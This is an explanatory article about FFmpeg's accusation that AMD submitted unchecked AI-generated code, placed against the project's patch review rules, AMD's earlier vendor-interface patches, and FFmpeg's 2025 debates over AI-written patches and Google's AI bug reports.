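# FFmpeg's accusation that AMD submitted unchecked AI-generated code

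## What FFmpeg is and how outside code gets into it

In January 2026 a developer at the chip maker AMD submitted a patch to FFmpeg, the open-source video and audio software. A patch is a proposed change to a program's source code that lists the lines to add and remove, and this one was meant to support AMD's graphics-programming kit on Windows. Zhao Zilli, an FFmpeg developer who reviewed it, asked for "a thorough manual review of all AI-generated code before submission", and FFmpeg then told AMD on X that Zhao was unhappy with AMD's "AI slop patches". The AMD developer replied that the contested parts came from personal experience and had nothing to do with AI. According to PCGamesN's *AMD just got accused of using AI-generated code*, the patch failed on technical grounds, after other commenters pointed out that FFmpeg could already use AMD's graphics chips by another route.

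"AI slop" is a derogatory term for AI output that someone passes on without enough human checking. The AI here is a large language model (LLM), a system that writes text and code on request. Whether an LLM wrote AMD's code, whether a person checked it and whether FFmpeg needed it are separate questions, because people also submit unchecked code that they wrote by hand, and carefully checked code may still duplicate something a project already has.

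### What the software does and who writes it

Digital video is normally compressed. A program has to decode it before anyone can watch or edit it, and encode it again to store or send it. FFmpeg does both, for formats ranging from old and obscure ones to the newest. It also splits files into their picture and sound streams, joins streams into new files, and applies filters, which change the video or audio, for example by resizing the picture. FFmpeg lists Linux, macOS, Windows and several others as supported systems. The command `ffmpeg -i input.mp4 output.avi` converts an MP4 file to AVI.

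Most people use FFmpeg through other software, because it also comes as a set of libraries of code that other developers build into their own programs. PCGamesN lists the Chrome browser, the video converter HandBrake, the recording and streaming program OBS Studio and the VLC media player among the programs that use it. Jean-Baptiste Kempf, who works with VideoLAN, the group behind VLC, writes in *FFmpeg 9.0* (2026) that VLC relies heavily on two of the libraries.

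FFmpeg describes itself as sustained almost entirely by volunteers, according to TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*. No single company develops it, and it gained its first governmental sponsor, Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, only in May 2024. Kempf counts more than 2,200 commits (accepted changes) from over 160 authors in version 9.0, which appeared in August 2026, four and a half months after version 8.1. The work is unevenly spread, with one developer, Niklas Haas, making more than 300 of those commits in a single library. Linuxiac's *FFmpeg 9.1 Released with Improved AAC Encoding, Vulkan Support* (2026) reported that version 9.1 followed in November.

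FFmpeg is short of patch reviews. In July 2020 Michael Niedermayer, a longtime FFmpeg developer, wrote that when he left a patch unreviewed the reason was "often simply time". He thought the project could get more reviews by adding reviewers, getting more reviews from each of them, or reducing the work per review. Steinar Gunderson (2020), in *Project orientation*, answered that much depended on the kind of shortage. If people were only temporarily short of time, the project needed a way to keep patches from being forgotten until somebody was free.

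Five years later developers were still arguing about it in *Recommendations to facilitation patch reviews on forgejo/ML?*, a thread on ffmpeg-devel, the project's mailing list. One participant wrote that FFmpeg had no shortage of patches, only of people with "the knowledge and will to review them". Another called this a chicken-and-egg problem, since some casual contributors grow into seasoned developers and reviewers. Nicolas George disagreed, arguing that anyone with the makings of a reviewer would become one without easier submission, and that easier submission would drown good patches in "crappy contributions" from people who had never read the guidelines. Neither side offered figures. Both assumed that reviewers' time was the limiting factor, and on that view a long patch with needless lines wastes their time even when every line works.

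### From submission to decision

For most of its history FFmpeg took patches by email. Lynne (2025), in *[PATCH] web*, a draft announcement by one of the project's developers, explains that the project changed this because discussions stalled, noise pushed patches down people's inboxes, and newcomers struggled to set up their email software. A tracking system had recorded 54,476 patches in nine years, roughly 17 a day, and had missed many others. After years of discussion and a vote, the project opened its own code-hosting site in the summer of 2025, using software called Forgejo. Contributors to the site open a pull request, a page that holds the patch and the comments on it, and the site runs automatic tests.

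The mailing list stayed open alongside Forgejo. Derek Buitenhuis (2025), replying to Lynne, called having both "basically the worst possible outcome", because few people could follow the two and fewer reviewers now looked at either. Rémi Denis-Courmont (2025) observed in the review thread that some maintainers, the developers responsible for particular parts of FFmpeg, had not set up Forgejo accounts or were refusing to. In release 8.0.1, FFmpeg's rulebook, *developer.texi*, still gave the mailing list as the only address for patches. By release 8.1, which came out on 16 March 2026, seven weeks after AMD's patch, contributors could choose either. AMD's patch arrived as pull request 21595, and a copy went out by email.

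FFmpeg's *Developer Documentation* describes how patches are reviewed. Reviewers comment, and the contributor must address every comment by changing the patch or arguing the point. Each new version is reviewed again, and FFmpeg rejects resubmissions that contain significant changes nobody asked for. Once a version passes review without further comments, it counts as approved, and a developer adds it to the official source code. A small patch can go through this process immediately. Large ones generally take many rounds, and a review can take several weeks when the reviewers are busy.

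The same documentation covers refusal in much less detail. It lists a few faults that lead to rejection, such as mixing cosmetic and functional changes, but gives no procedure for turning down a feature the project does not want. In practice, that happens in the discussion, and the pull request is closed instead of merged.

Anyone may review a patch, but only the developers named in a file called MAINTAINERS can add one to the official code. The file also shows who looks after each part. People join the list by submitting a patch to the file, which goes through the usual review. Even developers with access must not change code that someone else actively maintains without that person's permission. If nobody responds to their patch within a reasonable time (three days for a small change, a week for a big one), they may add it on their own judgement. Contributors without access always need a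 developer to add their patches.

If reviewers cannot settle a disagreement, it may go to a five-member Technical Committee. FFmpeg's *Community*, the project's account of its own organisation, makes the committee's decisions binding on all contributors. The committee normally has 96 hours to decide, and the matter then stays closed for a year unless a majority of the General Assembly reopens it. The Assembly is the project's highest authority and elects the committee every year. It consists of everyone who has written more than 20 patches in the past 36 months, plus people it votes in. A separate Community Committee, also with five members, handles personal conflicts and enforces a code of conduct that requires members to be "friendly and respectful towards others and third parties". It can withdraw a member's right to add code or temporarily ban someone.

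### The rules for a patch

FFmpeg's rules run from broad duties to the placing of a single character. The wording here is that of release 8.1.

FFmpeg wants each patch "as small as possible while still keeping it as a logical unit", whether that unit touches one file or ten. Its checklist for contributors includes making sure that a smaller patch, or simpler final code, could not do the same job. It also includes explaining what the patch changes and why, with the advantages and disadvantages for users. These explanations bear on whether the project needs the code at all, however well written it is.

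Before submitting, contributors should run the regression tests with `make fate`. These run FFmpeg on known material and compare the output with stored results, so they catch a patch that breaks something that used to work. They cannot show that a new feature works unless somebody has written a test for it, so under the checklist, contributors should also include tests with every new module or explain why there are none.

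Named people are responsible for each change. Its author and the developer who adds it both "should try to fix issues their commit causes". The rules in release 8.1 did not mention AI tools, which FFmpeg's developers had already quarrelled over in 2025. An author who used an LLM was therefore as responsible for the result as one who typed every line.

When FFmpeg's developers accept code into the official version, they also take on its upkeep. The project presents this as a benefit to companies, which otherwise have to rework their private changes whenever the main program changes. For the developers, it means work that continues long after the review.

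The remaining rules that matter to the AMD case are about style:

- Every nontrivial function (a named block of code that does one job) should have a comment above it explaining what it does, "even if it is just one sentence". This sets a minimum. How many comments are too many is left to the reviewer's taste.
- In the C language, in which most of FFmpeg is written, an asterisk marks a pointer, a variable that holds the memory address of some other data. FFmpeg attaches the asterisk to the variable's name, as in `AVStream *stream`, and not to the type, as in `AVStream* stream`. The two mean the same to the computer.
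- New names should not end in `_t`. POSIX, a standard for Unix-like operating systems, reserves that ending for the system's own use, so a program that invents such a name risks a clash if the system later adopts it.

AMD's patch broke the last two of these in places. Neither mistake would stop the program from working, and neither is evidence of AI, since people who are used to other projects' conventions make both. But they do suggest that nobody had checked the code against FFmpeg's rules.

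### Graphics processors and the ways to program them

A GPU, or graphics processor, is a chip that runs many simple calculations at once. This suits video, because a single high-definition frame has about two million pixels and a filter often does the same arithmetic for each one. FFmpeg's `scale_cuda` filter, for example, uses a GPU to resize the picture. It calculates each pixel of the new picture from nearby pixels of the old one, and the GPU does many of these calculations in parallel, leaving the main processor free for other work.

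A program uses a GPU through an interface, which is a set of commands that the chip's driver accepts. The `cuda` in the filter's name refers to CUDA, Nvidia's system for writing programs that run on its own GPUs. FFmpeg has supported CUDA for years.

The January 2026 patch was meant to bring HIP (Heterogeneous-compute Interface for Portability) to FFmpeg. HIP is AMD's counterpart to CUDA and closely resembles it. *PR #21595 opened by Steven Xiao (younengxiao)* (2026) describes HIP as a way to write portable code for fairly recent AMD GPUs, and presents the patch as groundwork, "similar to the existing CUDA support", on which developers could later build filters like `scale_cuda`.

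Vulkan is an open standard that lets programs use GPUs from different companies to draw on the screen, do calculations or decode video. FFmpeg had a Vulkan filter for resizing video, `scale_vulkan`, as early as version 4.3 in June 2020. In August 2025 it added encoders and decoders that run as ordinary calculations on any GPU with a suitable Vulkan driver. By the time AMD proposed HIP, FFmpeg could already resize video on an AMD chip using Vulkan. HIP could still be useful, since one interface may be faster or easier to program than another for a given task, but AMD needed to explain what it would add.

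AMD has another interface, the Advanced Media Framework (AMF). Unlike HIP, which is for general calculations, AMF gives programs access to the parts of AMD's chips built for video, such as the circuits that encode and decode it. FFmpeg contains AMF code, including a filter called `vpp_amf` that arrived with version 8.1. Phoronix's *AMD Aims For AMF Decode In FFmpeg, Questioned Over Vulkan Video Commitment* reported that Lynne, who had done much of FFmpeg's Vulkan work, asked whether there was any reason to add more AMF code when Vulkan would soon offer the features AMD needed.

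## AMD's earlier code in FFmpeg and the objection to vendor interfaces, 2017 to 2025

AMD's developers had been submitting code to FFmpeg for more than eight years when the HIP patch arrived. Their patches had started two long arguments, neither of which involved AI. One was about whether FFmpeg should include files that describe AMD's software, and the other was about whether it needed an interface for one company's chips when a shared one could do the same work.

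### The 2017 encoder and AMD's header file

In 2017 Mikhail Mironov of AMD submitted a patch that let FFmpeg use AMD's AMF library to encode video in two common formats, H.264 and HEVC. A C program that calls a library needs the library's header files, which list its functions and the data they expect. Mironov's patch added AMD's header to FFmpeg's own source code. *Added HW H.264 and HEVC encoding for AMD GPUs* (Almer, 2017) quotes a version of the patch in which the header was 1,755 lines long, almost three times the length of the main encoder file.

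In *Added HW accelerated H.264 and HEVC encoding for AMD GPUs*, a developer posting as wm4 (2017) objected to including AMD's headers in FFmpeg, arguing that people who wanted AMF should install the headers themselves, as they did for other libraries. FFmpeg included Nvidia's headers, but Nvidia had put its latest development kit behind two registrations, one of which needed manual approval. wm4 did not expect AMD's headers to be that hard to get.

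Mironov replied that Nvidia would then have an unfair advantage only because it had made its kit hard to get. Mark Thompson, who reviewed the patch, saw little benefit in bundling the headers. Thompson (2017) argued in *Added HW accelerated H.264 and HEVC encoding for AMD GPUs* that bundled headers have to follow the newest version of the library, which causes problems for the many people running older versions. AMD could ship the headers with its own software, or publish them where every program could use them.

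Thompson accepted part of Mironov's complaint. An ordinary FFmpeg build supported Nvidia's hardware automatically, so leaving out AMD's headers made AMD in some sense second-class. In *On in-tree external headers* (2017), he proposed banning external headers from every company.

Other developers disagreed. Timo Rothenpieler was "very much against" removing Nvidia's headers and saw no problem with adding AMD's, which would make the hardware support easier to get and maintain. In *AMD external header* (2017) he suggested limiting the exception mainly to headers for system libraries, in which he included the two companies' drivers. Almer also favoured including AMD's header. Mironov wrote that Thompson's attempt to set a policy had failed, and that to be neutral between hardware makers, a project should either add AMD's header or remove Nvidia's.

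A compromise ended the deadlock. On 27 November Thompson posted a version of the patch that used the headers AMD had already published on GitHub. The headers lacked some fixes that C programs needed, so Mironov published them the same day, according to the exchange in *[PATCH] Add HW H.264 and HEVC encoding for AMD GPUs* (2017). Thompson added the encoder to FFmpeg's official code a day later.

Rothenpieler himself removed Nvidia's headers three months later, on 27 February 2018, and they moved to a separate repository. He wrote in his commit message that external headers were "no longer welcome in the ffmpeg codebase because they increase the maintenance burden". Nicolas George doubted that the developers had agreed to this, but Rothenpieler (2018), in *compat*, replied that they had settled it months earlier. AMD's argument for equal treatment had therefore succeeded, although its own header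 had been rejected. AMD's HIP patch nevertheless added new header files to `compat`, the directory Mironov had chosen in 2017, and one of them was modelled on a CUDA header there.

Asked whether the AMD header would work outside Windows, Mironov (2017) said in *Added HW H.264 and HEVC encoding for AMD GPUs* that AMD planned to run AMF through Vulkan, first on Windows and then on Linux. He thought AMD might help bring Vulkan acceleration to FFmpeg in the process. Phoronix's *FFmpeg Adds AMD AMF Vulkan Support For Linux Users* later reported that FFmpeg had added the Linux support.

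### The AMF series of 2024 and 2025

On 14 February 2024 Dmitrii Ovchinnikov, also of AMD, posted nine patches that extended AMF beyond encoding. Phoronix listed decoders for H.264, HEVC and AV1 video, a filter for simple resizing and colour conversion, and another for more advanced upscaling. The first patch added a shared hardware context that the others depended on.

Such a context can spare FFmpeg from copying frames between the GPU and the computer's main memory, for example when it shrinks a 4K film to high definition. The GPU decodes each frame into its own memory. If the resizing filter cannot read the frame there, FFmpeg has to copy it to main memory for the filter, then copy the result back to the GPU for encoding. An ordinary 4K frame takes up about 12 megabytes, so at 60 frames a second the first copy alone moves about 750 megabytes every second.

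A hardware context holds FFmpeg's connection to the GPU. When the decoder, filter and encoder share one, they can pass along a frame's location, and the frame stays in GPU memory until the work is finished. FFmpeg already had contexts for several interfaces, including CUDA, Vulkan and Microsoft's Direct3D. AMF is partly a layer on top of Direct3D and Vulkan. The AMF code that FFmpeg eventually accepted tries Direct3D first on Windows, with Vulkan as the fallback, and uses only Vulkan on Linux.

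AMD promised "a significant performance uplift" when every step used AMF, but the patch description included no measurements. The description also mentioned SmartAccess Video, AMD's method of spreading video work over several sets of encoding and decoding circuits. With it, a computer that has both an AMD processor with built-in graphics and a separate AMD graphics card could use the two together.

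Ovchinnikov posted a second version, with ten patches, on 1 May, and Lynne questioned the need for it within three hours. Lynne (2024), in *[PATCH 01/10, v2] avutil*, cited the coming Vulkan features and pointed out that few people used AMF on Linux, where many distributions did not package it, and that Direct3D 12 was becoming more widely used on Windows. AMD had also released the code of its upscaling technology, FSR, by then.

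Ovchinnikov (2024), in *[PATCH 01/10, v2] avutil*, replied that encoders built on Vulkan or Direct3D 12 would offer fewer features than AMF for the foreseeable future. They would lack low-latency encoding, which matters for live video, and "PreAnalysis", which examines upcoming frames before deciding how to compress the current one. AMF also included a version of FSR made for video, whereas the FSR code AMD had released was for games.

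Lynne was not satisfied. AMD was proposing a lot of code for its own interface even though a standard one already overlapped with it, so Lynne asked, "Do you really not talk with each other over there?" Lynne also asked why FFmpeg should merge and maintain the code now, just as programs were starting to adopt Vulkan video.

Ovchinnikov's answer only partly addressed the question. Low latency and PreAnalysis are encoder features, and FFmpeg had had an AMF encoder since 2017, so these features were a reason to keep that encoder but less clearly a reason to add decoders, filters and a shared context. SmartAccess Video and the video version of FSR came closer to justifying the new code.

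The third version came on 30 May, and Lynne responded, "Still no answer to my question?" This time Ovchinnikov (2024), in *[PATCH 01/10, v3] avutil* repeated the earlier list and added that AMF's decoder and encoder used memory more efficiently on processors with built-in graphics, in ways that the standard interfaces did not allow. He also promised more advanced filters.

In October Ovchinnikov cut the series to five patches and sent it again. Anton Khirnov, another FFmpeg developer, was blunter than Lynne. Khirnov (2024), in *[PATCH 1/5] avutil* asked, "Why yet another crappy hardware API [programming interface]?" and said that FFmpeg had more special hardware decoders than the number it wanted, "which is 0". Khirnov also called much of the context code "a cargo cult", meaning that it copied the form of other code without a good reason, and said that Thompson had made the same criticism.

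Mironov, still at AMD seven years after the encoder patch, answered this time (Mironov (2024), in *[PATCH 1/5] avutil*). He listed control over the decoding circuits' power use, a choice of decoding circuits, faster CPU access to video memory, and filters that FFmpeg could easily add later. He said AMD would also soon offer AMF for the MA35D, its dedicated video card, so the same FFmpeg code would serve both the card and ordinary GPUs.

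That last benefit was not yet available when version 6 appeared on 22 January 2025. A reviewer posting as epirat07 (2025), in *[PATCH v6 1/5] avutil* asked how to test the code with an MA35D. Ovchinnikov (2025), in *[PATCH v6 1/5] avutil* replied that the work was still in progress and that he would send separate patches for it. On 29 January he said he would add the series in a few days if nobody commented.

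The shared context entered FFmpeg's official code on 4 February 2025, almost a year after it was first posted. The patch's version numbers had reached six by then, and it added 718 lines across nine files. The two AMF filters went in the same day (Pavlov, 2025, *avfilter/scale_amf*). FFmpeg also added the AMF decoders.

Vulkan had meanwhile partly caught up. FFmpeg 6.1 could already decode video through it, and *H.264/H.265 Vulkan Encoder Support Merged Into FFmpeg* (Larabel, 2024) reported that H.264 and HEVC encoders were added on 17 September 2024. Lynne had been right that Vulkan encoding was close, and FFmpeg had it more than four months before it accepted the AMF context. The H.264 encoder matched the features of FFmpeg's encoder for VA-API, another interface to video hardware. Matching AMF would have taken more, so this did not disprove Ovchinnikov's claim about missing features.

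### What the overlap costs and what it offers

The code needed maintenance three days after it was merged. On 7 February 2025, Kacper Michajłow fixed a crash in the AMF context that had been found through mpv, a media player that uses FFmpeg. Reviewers had missed the bug through six versions of the code and a year of discussion. When AMF failed to start, FFmpeg's clean-up code tried to use an object that it had never created. A missing AMD library was enough to cause this, so the bug could crash FFmpeg on computers with no AMD hardware.

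Shared interfaces need repairs too. FFmpeg's *Commit graph* for its Direct3D 12 encoders, which work with chips from several companies, lists five small corrections by Michajłow between July and October 2025. The objection to overlapping interfaces is that developers have to repeat this kind of work for each one. AMD did some of it for AMF, though FFmpeg cannot require a company to keep paying for such work. Ovchinnikov improved the AMF encoder in March 2025. In June he connected the shared context to Direct3D 12 and added that change to the official code himself.

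The main argument for a vendor interface is that it can offer new functions sooner. AMD can add a function to AMF whenever it releases a driver, while companies have to agree on a common design before a function joins a shared standard. GPUOpen's *AMD Advanced Media Framework*, AMD's developer page, lists several such additions. AMF 1.4.35 added a mode that uses several hardware encoders at once, and 1.4.36 added AV1 support for B-frames, which save space by reusing data from both earlier and later frames. The list does not say when Vulkan offered the same functions, so it does not show how long AMD's lead lasted.

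The value of the lead depends on the user. Low latency may matter a great deal to someone streaming live from an AMD card, but someone converting a holiday video probably won't notice which interface FFmpeg used. Lynne's question was therefore reasonable to ask about any new vendor code, and commenters asked a similar one about the HIP patch in 2026. AMD answered best when it named a specific function that users could not get otherwise, and reviewers had much less to judge when it promised future filters and cards.

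### Code accepted from the AMD developer

The AMD developer who sent the HIP patch had worked on neither the 2017 encoder nor, as far as the mailing-list exchanges show, the AMF series. His contributions were to FFmpeg's Direct3D 12 encoders. FFmpeg's log shows three changes from him that the project accepted in the eight weeks before the HIP patch:

- On 4 December 2025 it accepted "intra refresh". Video normally includes an occasional complete frame from which a player can recover after an error. Intra refresh spreads that information over several frames, which keeps the amount of data steadier.
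- On 22 December it accepted a setting for how precisely the encoder tracks movement between frames. Lower precision can save time or power.
- On 12 January 2026 it accepted support for regions of interest, so that a user can give one part of the picture, such as a face, better quality than the rest.

He had tested at least the first of these on real hardware. In *PR #20994*, his pull request for intra refresh, he reported that it worked on AMD's GPUs for H.264 and HEVC but failed on Nvidia's. He traced the failure to Nvidia's driver, which listed the feature as supported but set its maximum length to zero, and he described this as a limitation of the driver.

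This record suggests that he was not new to FFmpeg and knew how it reviewed patches. It does not show how carefully he prepared the HIP patch, which was a different kind of proposal. The three accepted changes added functions to encoders that FFmpeg already had, through an interface that several chip makers support. HIP would have given the project another AMD interface to maintain. FFmpeg continued to accept his Direct3D 12 work after the dispute, including a change on 25 February 2026, a month after the HIP patch, that gives users clearer error messages when their hardware lacks a feature.

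## FFmpeg's disputes over AI-written patches and AI bug reports in 2025

In the months after FFmpeg accepted AMD's AMF code, other people began submitting code that they openly credited to an LLM, and FFmpeg's developers had to decide whether that made a difference.

### The first openly AI-made patches

By the summer, FFmpeg had rejected at least one series of patches marked as AI-generated. Alexander Strasser, who has helped to run FFmpeg's bug tracker, mentioned it on the mailing list on 1 July. Strasser (2025), in *[RFC] Introducing policies regarding "AI" contributions*, linked to the series in the list's archive for April, but did not describe what it would have added or what reviewers had found wrong with it. He wrote only that the developers had rejected it without explicitly discussing AI-generated code. The rejection is therefore weak evidence of FFmpeg's attitude to AI, since the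 project also rejects patches written by people.

On 12 May a newcomer who signed as Jim offered FFmpeg a video filter for wave effects, generated by prompting Microsoft's Copilot. Jim could not tell whether Copilot had invented the filter or taken it from another version of FFmpeg, and had found one online reference to a file called `wavefilt.c`. Jim also apologised for not sending the code the way FFmpeg recommends.

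The reply, in *Enhanced waves filter* (2025), explained how to prepare a proper patch, with documentation and a test. It also said, "You (not Copilot) need to be the author of every line you submit." Jim would have to rewrite any code that an LLM had suggested, understand it and be able to explain all of it. A disclaimer at the end stated that AI had generated the reply too.

FFmpeg had no written rule of that kind. Whoever sent the reply had let an LLM present a policy as settled seven weeks before the developers started discussing it. Jim's uncertainty about where the filter came from was still a problem, because nobody can license code to FFmpeg without the right to do so.

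### The search for a policy in July 2025

Strasser wanted his thread to lead to a policy, and his first reason was quality. He wrote that LLM code "looks generally plausible but is often subtly wrong". A generated decoder might play every sample file correctly and still read past the end of its memory when somebody opens a damaged one. By then the sender may have moved on. Reviewers, other developers or other projects have to find and fix the fault, which takes more work the longer it stays hidden.

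His other reason was licensing. LLMs are trained on code under many different licences, some of it probably with no licence, and may reproduce parts of it. FFmpeg lets others use and change its code on certain conditions, but it cannot give that permission for code that belongs to someone else. Strasser thought the risk might not matter for small changes but seemed high for complete components. Three days later he added that copied code would put everyone who used FFmpeg at risk, including companies.

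Gyan Doshi raised the main practical objection within half an hour of the first message. Doshi (2025) wrote that unless a patch is marked or has telltale signs, "the project can't stop such AI code getting in". A reviewer might suspect AI because of odd comments or needless checks, but people write those too, and a careful AI user can delete them before submitting. A policy therefore has to be useful even when reviewers cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

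Leo Izen (2025) favoured a blanket ban on LLM code. The reason was legal, because Izen expected that review would ideally catch poor code. Izen, who was not a lawyer, thought a ban might be safer than hiring a lawyer to find out how FFmpeg could accept such code. Strasser also leaned towards a ban. Comparing two other projects' policies, he preferred the Linux distribution Gentoo's to that of the compiler project LLVM, which allowed AI tools as long as contributors had the right to license the results. He thought contributors could rarely be sure they had that right.

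A ban would depend on contributors' honesty. FFmpeg would have turned Jim away for disclosing that he used Copilot, while someone who didn't disclose it could have got the same filter accepted. Any copied code in the filter would have caused the same legal trouble. Strasser accepted that FFmpeg could not reliably keep LLM code out. He still wanted something in writing because he expected some people to read it before submitting, and reviewers could point to it when they caught such code. These benefits are modest, but they don't require reviewers to catch every case.

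Nicolas George (2025) thought FFmpeg could deal with the licence problem by being firm about quality, because code submitted straight from an LLM would be so bad that reviewers would refuse it anyway. He saw no copyright problem if someone used an LLM to try out an unfamiliar and badly documented interface, then rewrote the code properly. But relying on quality review only works if bad AI code is easy to recognise, and Strasser's complaint was that it looks fine. Quality review could also let through good code that had been copied.

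Michael Niedermayer did not understand the thinking behind a policy. Niedermayer (2025) argued that AI tools were not going away, so FFmpeg should give them copies of its source code, bug tracker and mailing list. A tool with access to FFmpeg's own code would be more likely to use it than "random bits of code off the internet" under licences that might not fit. The copies would also protect FFmpeg's servers. Niedermayer imagined a developer asking an LLM to search the archive. The site's barrier against automated visitors would block the LLM, and the developer would end up with a script that floods the site with requests.

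His plan would apply to both marked and unmarked code. But he gave no evidence that it would reduce copying, and an LLM given FFmpeg's code can still reproduce other code from its training data.

Doshi had suggested that FFmpeg could at best require people to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the result. Disclosure also relies on honesty, but people have less reason to hide their use of AI if admitting it does not automatically get their patch rejected. A developer posting as softworkz (2025) proposed a stricter standard of responsibility, under which submitters should closely understand every line and a remark such as "I don't know what it does, but it's working" should be grounds for rejection.

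This proposal works best for unmarked code, because a reviewer can ask about any line without knowing where it came from. But asking questions takes reviewers' time, and a contributor could have an LLM write the answers. softworkz wanted people to mark AI-written messages as well, but unmarked messages would be as hard for reviewers to detect as unmarked code.

softworkz also warned that AI was improving so fast that a policy based on poor code might be out of date before FFmpeg had agreed on it. The day before, an LLM had written softworkz a set of scripts for managing cloud services in a fraction of the usual time, though only under close supervision. In many other attempts the LLM had cost more time than it saved. For work on FFmpeg itself, softworkz had so far found LLMs useful only for reviewing changes.

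Kacper Michajłow wanted FFmpeg to judge code regardless of how it was made. Michajłow (2025) pointed out that nobody opens a patch by naming their text editor and keyboard, and he saw no technical reason to treat an LLM differently. compn (2025), another regular on the list, would have welcomed an LLM-written decoder for a format that FFmpeg could not yet play. compn expected it to have bugs, as human code does, but guessed that it would be better than the disassembled Windows code FFmpeg had accepted in the past. On copyright, compn had no objection if the LLM had been trained on code under the GPL, a common open-source licence, though a reviewer cannot check that by reading a patch.

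Judging code by quality alone removes the need to detect AI-written code. Strasser replied that somebody still has to find out whether the code is good, which takes longer when all of it looks plausible, and that FFmpeg also needs people who understand the code. Michajłow partly came to agree, writing on 5 July that he trusted experienced developers whatever tools they used, but that people should not submit AI-made code they did not understand. He was especially critical of services that automatically turn bug descriptions into pull requests, because the reviewer's comments then become prompts for the LLM. He said FFmpeg should treat fully automated patches as spam.

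Rémi Denis-Courmont (2025) argued that the existing rules were enough, because bad patches and copyright violations were older than LLMs and FFmpeg already had ways of dealing with them. He said a new rule would also have to define what counted as AI, which would get harder as ordinary code-completion tools and LLMs grew more alike. He conceded that LLM patches might one day overwhelm reviewers, but called this "highly speculative".

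Strasser feared that it could happen. LLMs let people produce a lot of code with little effort, and FFmpeg had long been short of reviewers. But he agreed that the project might not need to act in advance. Denis-Courmont's approach would have taken no effort to adopt and did not depend on detecting AI-written code, but it left reviewers with all the extra work.

On 7 July Niedermayer suggested adding a sentence to FFmpeg's documentation: "tools should be used to reduce workload on maintainers not increase it". People who repeatedly sent poor patches might wait longer for replies, which would give everyone a reason to send good ones. FFmpeg could apply this without knowing what tools anyone had used, although it would do little about a newcomer's first bad patch. No suggestion from the thread became a rule, and FFmpeg's rulebook still did not cover AI when the dispute with AMD began.

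### AI code in a patch that FFmpeg had already accepted

On 30 July Kieran Kunhya, a longtime FFmpeg contributor, told the mailing list that there was "strong evidence" that AI had written the TLS code in a patch for WHIP, a protocol for sending live video to a streaming server. The code was not marked as AI-written. TLS is the encryption that protects most web traffic, so mistakes in it can expose private data. Kunhya said the patch had gone into the official code without review on the mailing list. He wanted the AI code removed before the next release and also sent his message to the Technical Committee.

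The contributor, signing as Jack (2025), confirmed part of this. Jack was working on WHIP through Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to contribute to open-source projects. Jack had used AI to write the functions that convert certificates and encryption keys between two text formats, and had tested them locally but thought them too simple to need checking against the official internet standards. Jack said people had written the rest by hand, including the parts that had to follow those standards closely, and apologised and promised not to do it again.

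FFmpeg's developers could sometimes recognise AI code, but in this case they did so only after accepting it, and they had to rely on Jack's account of how much there was. A disclosure rule would have told reviewers which functions to read most carefully. If they had judged the code by quality alone, someone would have had to find a fault in those functions, and Kunhya's email did not name one. He wrote that "it goes without saying why this is bad" and linked to further discussion on FFmpeg's code-hosting site.

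Jack had also checked the code, at least by running it. That would have met some people's idea of a human check, but softworkz's standard was understanding every line. A rule for reviewers would also do little about patches that bypass them. On 4 July, Strasser had asked what FFmpeg should do about developers with access who might submit AI code and add it themselves after giving notice. Nobody had settled the question when the WHIP patch came up.

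### The bug report from Google

In October FFmpeg had a dispute with Google over Big Sleep, an AI tool that looked for flaws in existing code. The tool came from Google's AI company, DeepMind, and its team of security researchers, Project Zero. It found a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for Smush, a video format from the games company LucasArts. Rudra (2025), in *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, reported that the bug affected the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a Star Wars game from 1995. TechSpot called the bug "medium-impact" and reported that FFmpeg's developers quickly fixed it.

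On 30 October FFmpeg posted about the fix on X, adding that the project "aims to play every video file ever made". In another post, it asked whether it was fair for "trillion-dollar corporations" to run AI on "people's hobby code" and expect volunteers to fix what it found. FFmpeg also called the finding "CVE slop", referring to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each known security flaw its own number.

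FFmpeg used "slop" in a slightly unusual sense when it complained about Google's bug report. The bug was real, but FFmpeg objected that a rich company had handed volunteers a minor problem without a fix. When FFmpeg's account called AMD's code "slop" three months later, readers could not tell from the word alone whether the code was wrong, unchecked or simply unwelcome.

Google's 90-day deadline for developers to fix a flaw added to the resentment (Google Project Zero, 2019). If developers release a fix in that time, Google publishes the details of the flaw 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes them on day 90, when attackers can read about a flaw that users still have no protection against.

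In July 2025 Google began a trial of early public notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now names the company or project that received the report, the product, the date and the deadline. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these notices, includes a flaw in Apple's macOS reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The trial also covers Big Sleep, according to thenote.app's *Policy and Disclosure*.

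Some press accounts made the policy sound harsher than it was. Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* reported that Google disclosed the vulnerabilities themselves within a week. The early notice gives no technical details, so an attacker learns that a product has a flaw but not where it is.

Google wanted fixes to reach users sooner. Tim Willis (2025) of Project Zero explained that a shared component is often fixed long before the products built on it include the new version. With early notice, the companies that make those products know to expect a fix. That is a sensible aim for FFmpeg, whose code is inside so many other programs, but the notice gives the volunteers no more time to write the fix and makes their deadline public. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had "mixed feelings" about the policy.

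Slashdot took its headline from a report in the trade publication The New Stack, which summed up FFmpeg's demand as "Fund Us or Stop Sending Bugs". It also mentioned Nick Wellnhofer, who had resigned as maintainer of libxml2, a library that all the major web browsers use, because he could not keep up with unpaid work on security reports. In a 2026 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for FFmpeg*), Jean-Baptiste Kempf of VideoLAN brought up "the Google fiasco" while discussing maintainer burnout.

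There is a good case for reporting even obscure bugs. Few people watch videos from the game Rebel Assault II, but an attacker could build a harmful file in an old game format, give it an innocent name and send it to someone who has never heard of the game. Kunhya explained in the same interview that a file whose name ends in .mp4 "may be something completely different", and FFmpeg has to handle whatever is inside. One commenter in *FFmpeg dealing with a security researcher*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, added that many devices contain old versions of FFmpeg.

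Developers were still working on the decoder in July 2025. FFmpeg's *July 2025 Archives by thread* (2025) lists patches to make it check the size and position of pictures before using them, a common defence against damaged or malicious files.

Google's earlier work on FFmpeg also supports the case for reporting bugs. Google had tested FFmpeg by fuzzing it, or feeding it many deliberately damaged files to see which ones made it crash. It contacted Niedermayer with its first results, and he submitted the first fix on 24 January 2012. Google (2014) reported that several dozen rounds followed over two years, each typically producing fewer crashes than the one before. Some bugs made FFmpeg read or write outside its allotted memory, which attackers can sometimes exploit to steal data or take over a program.

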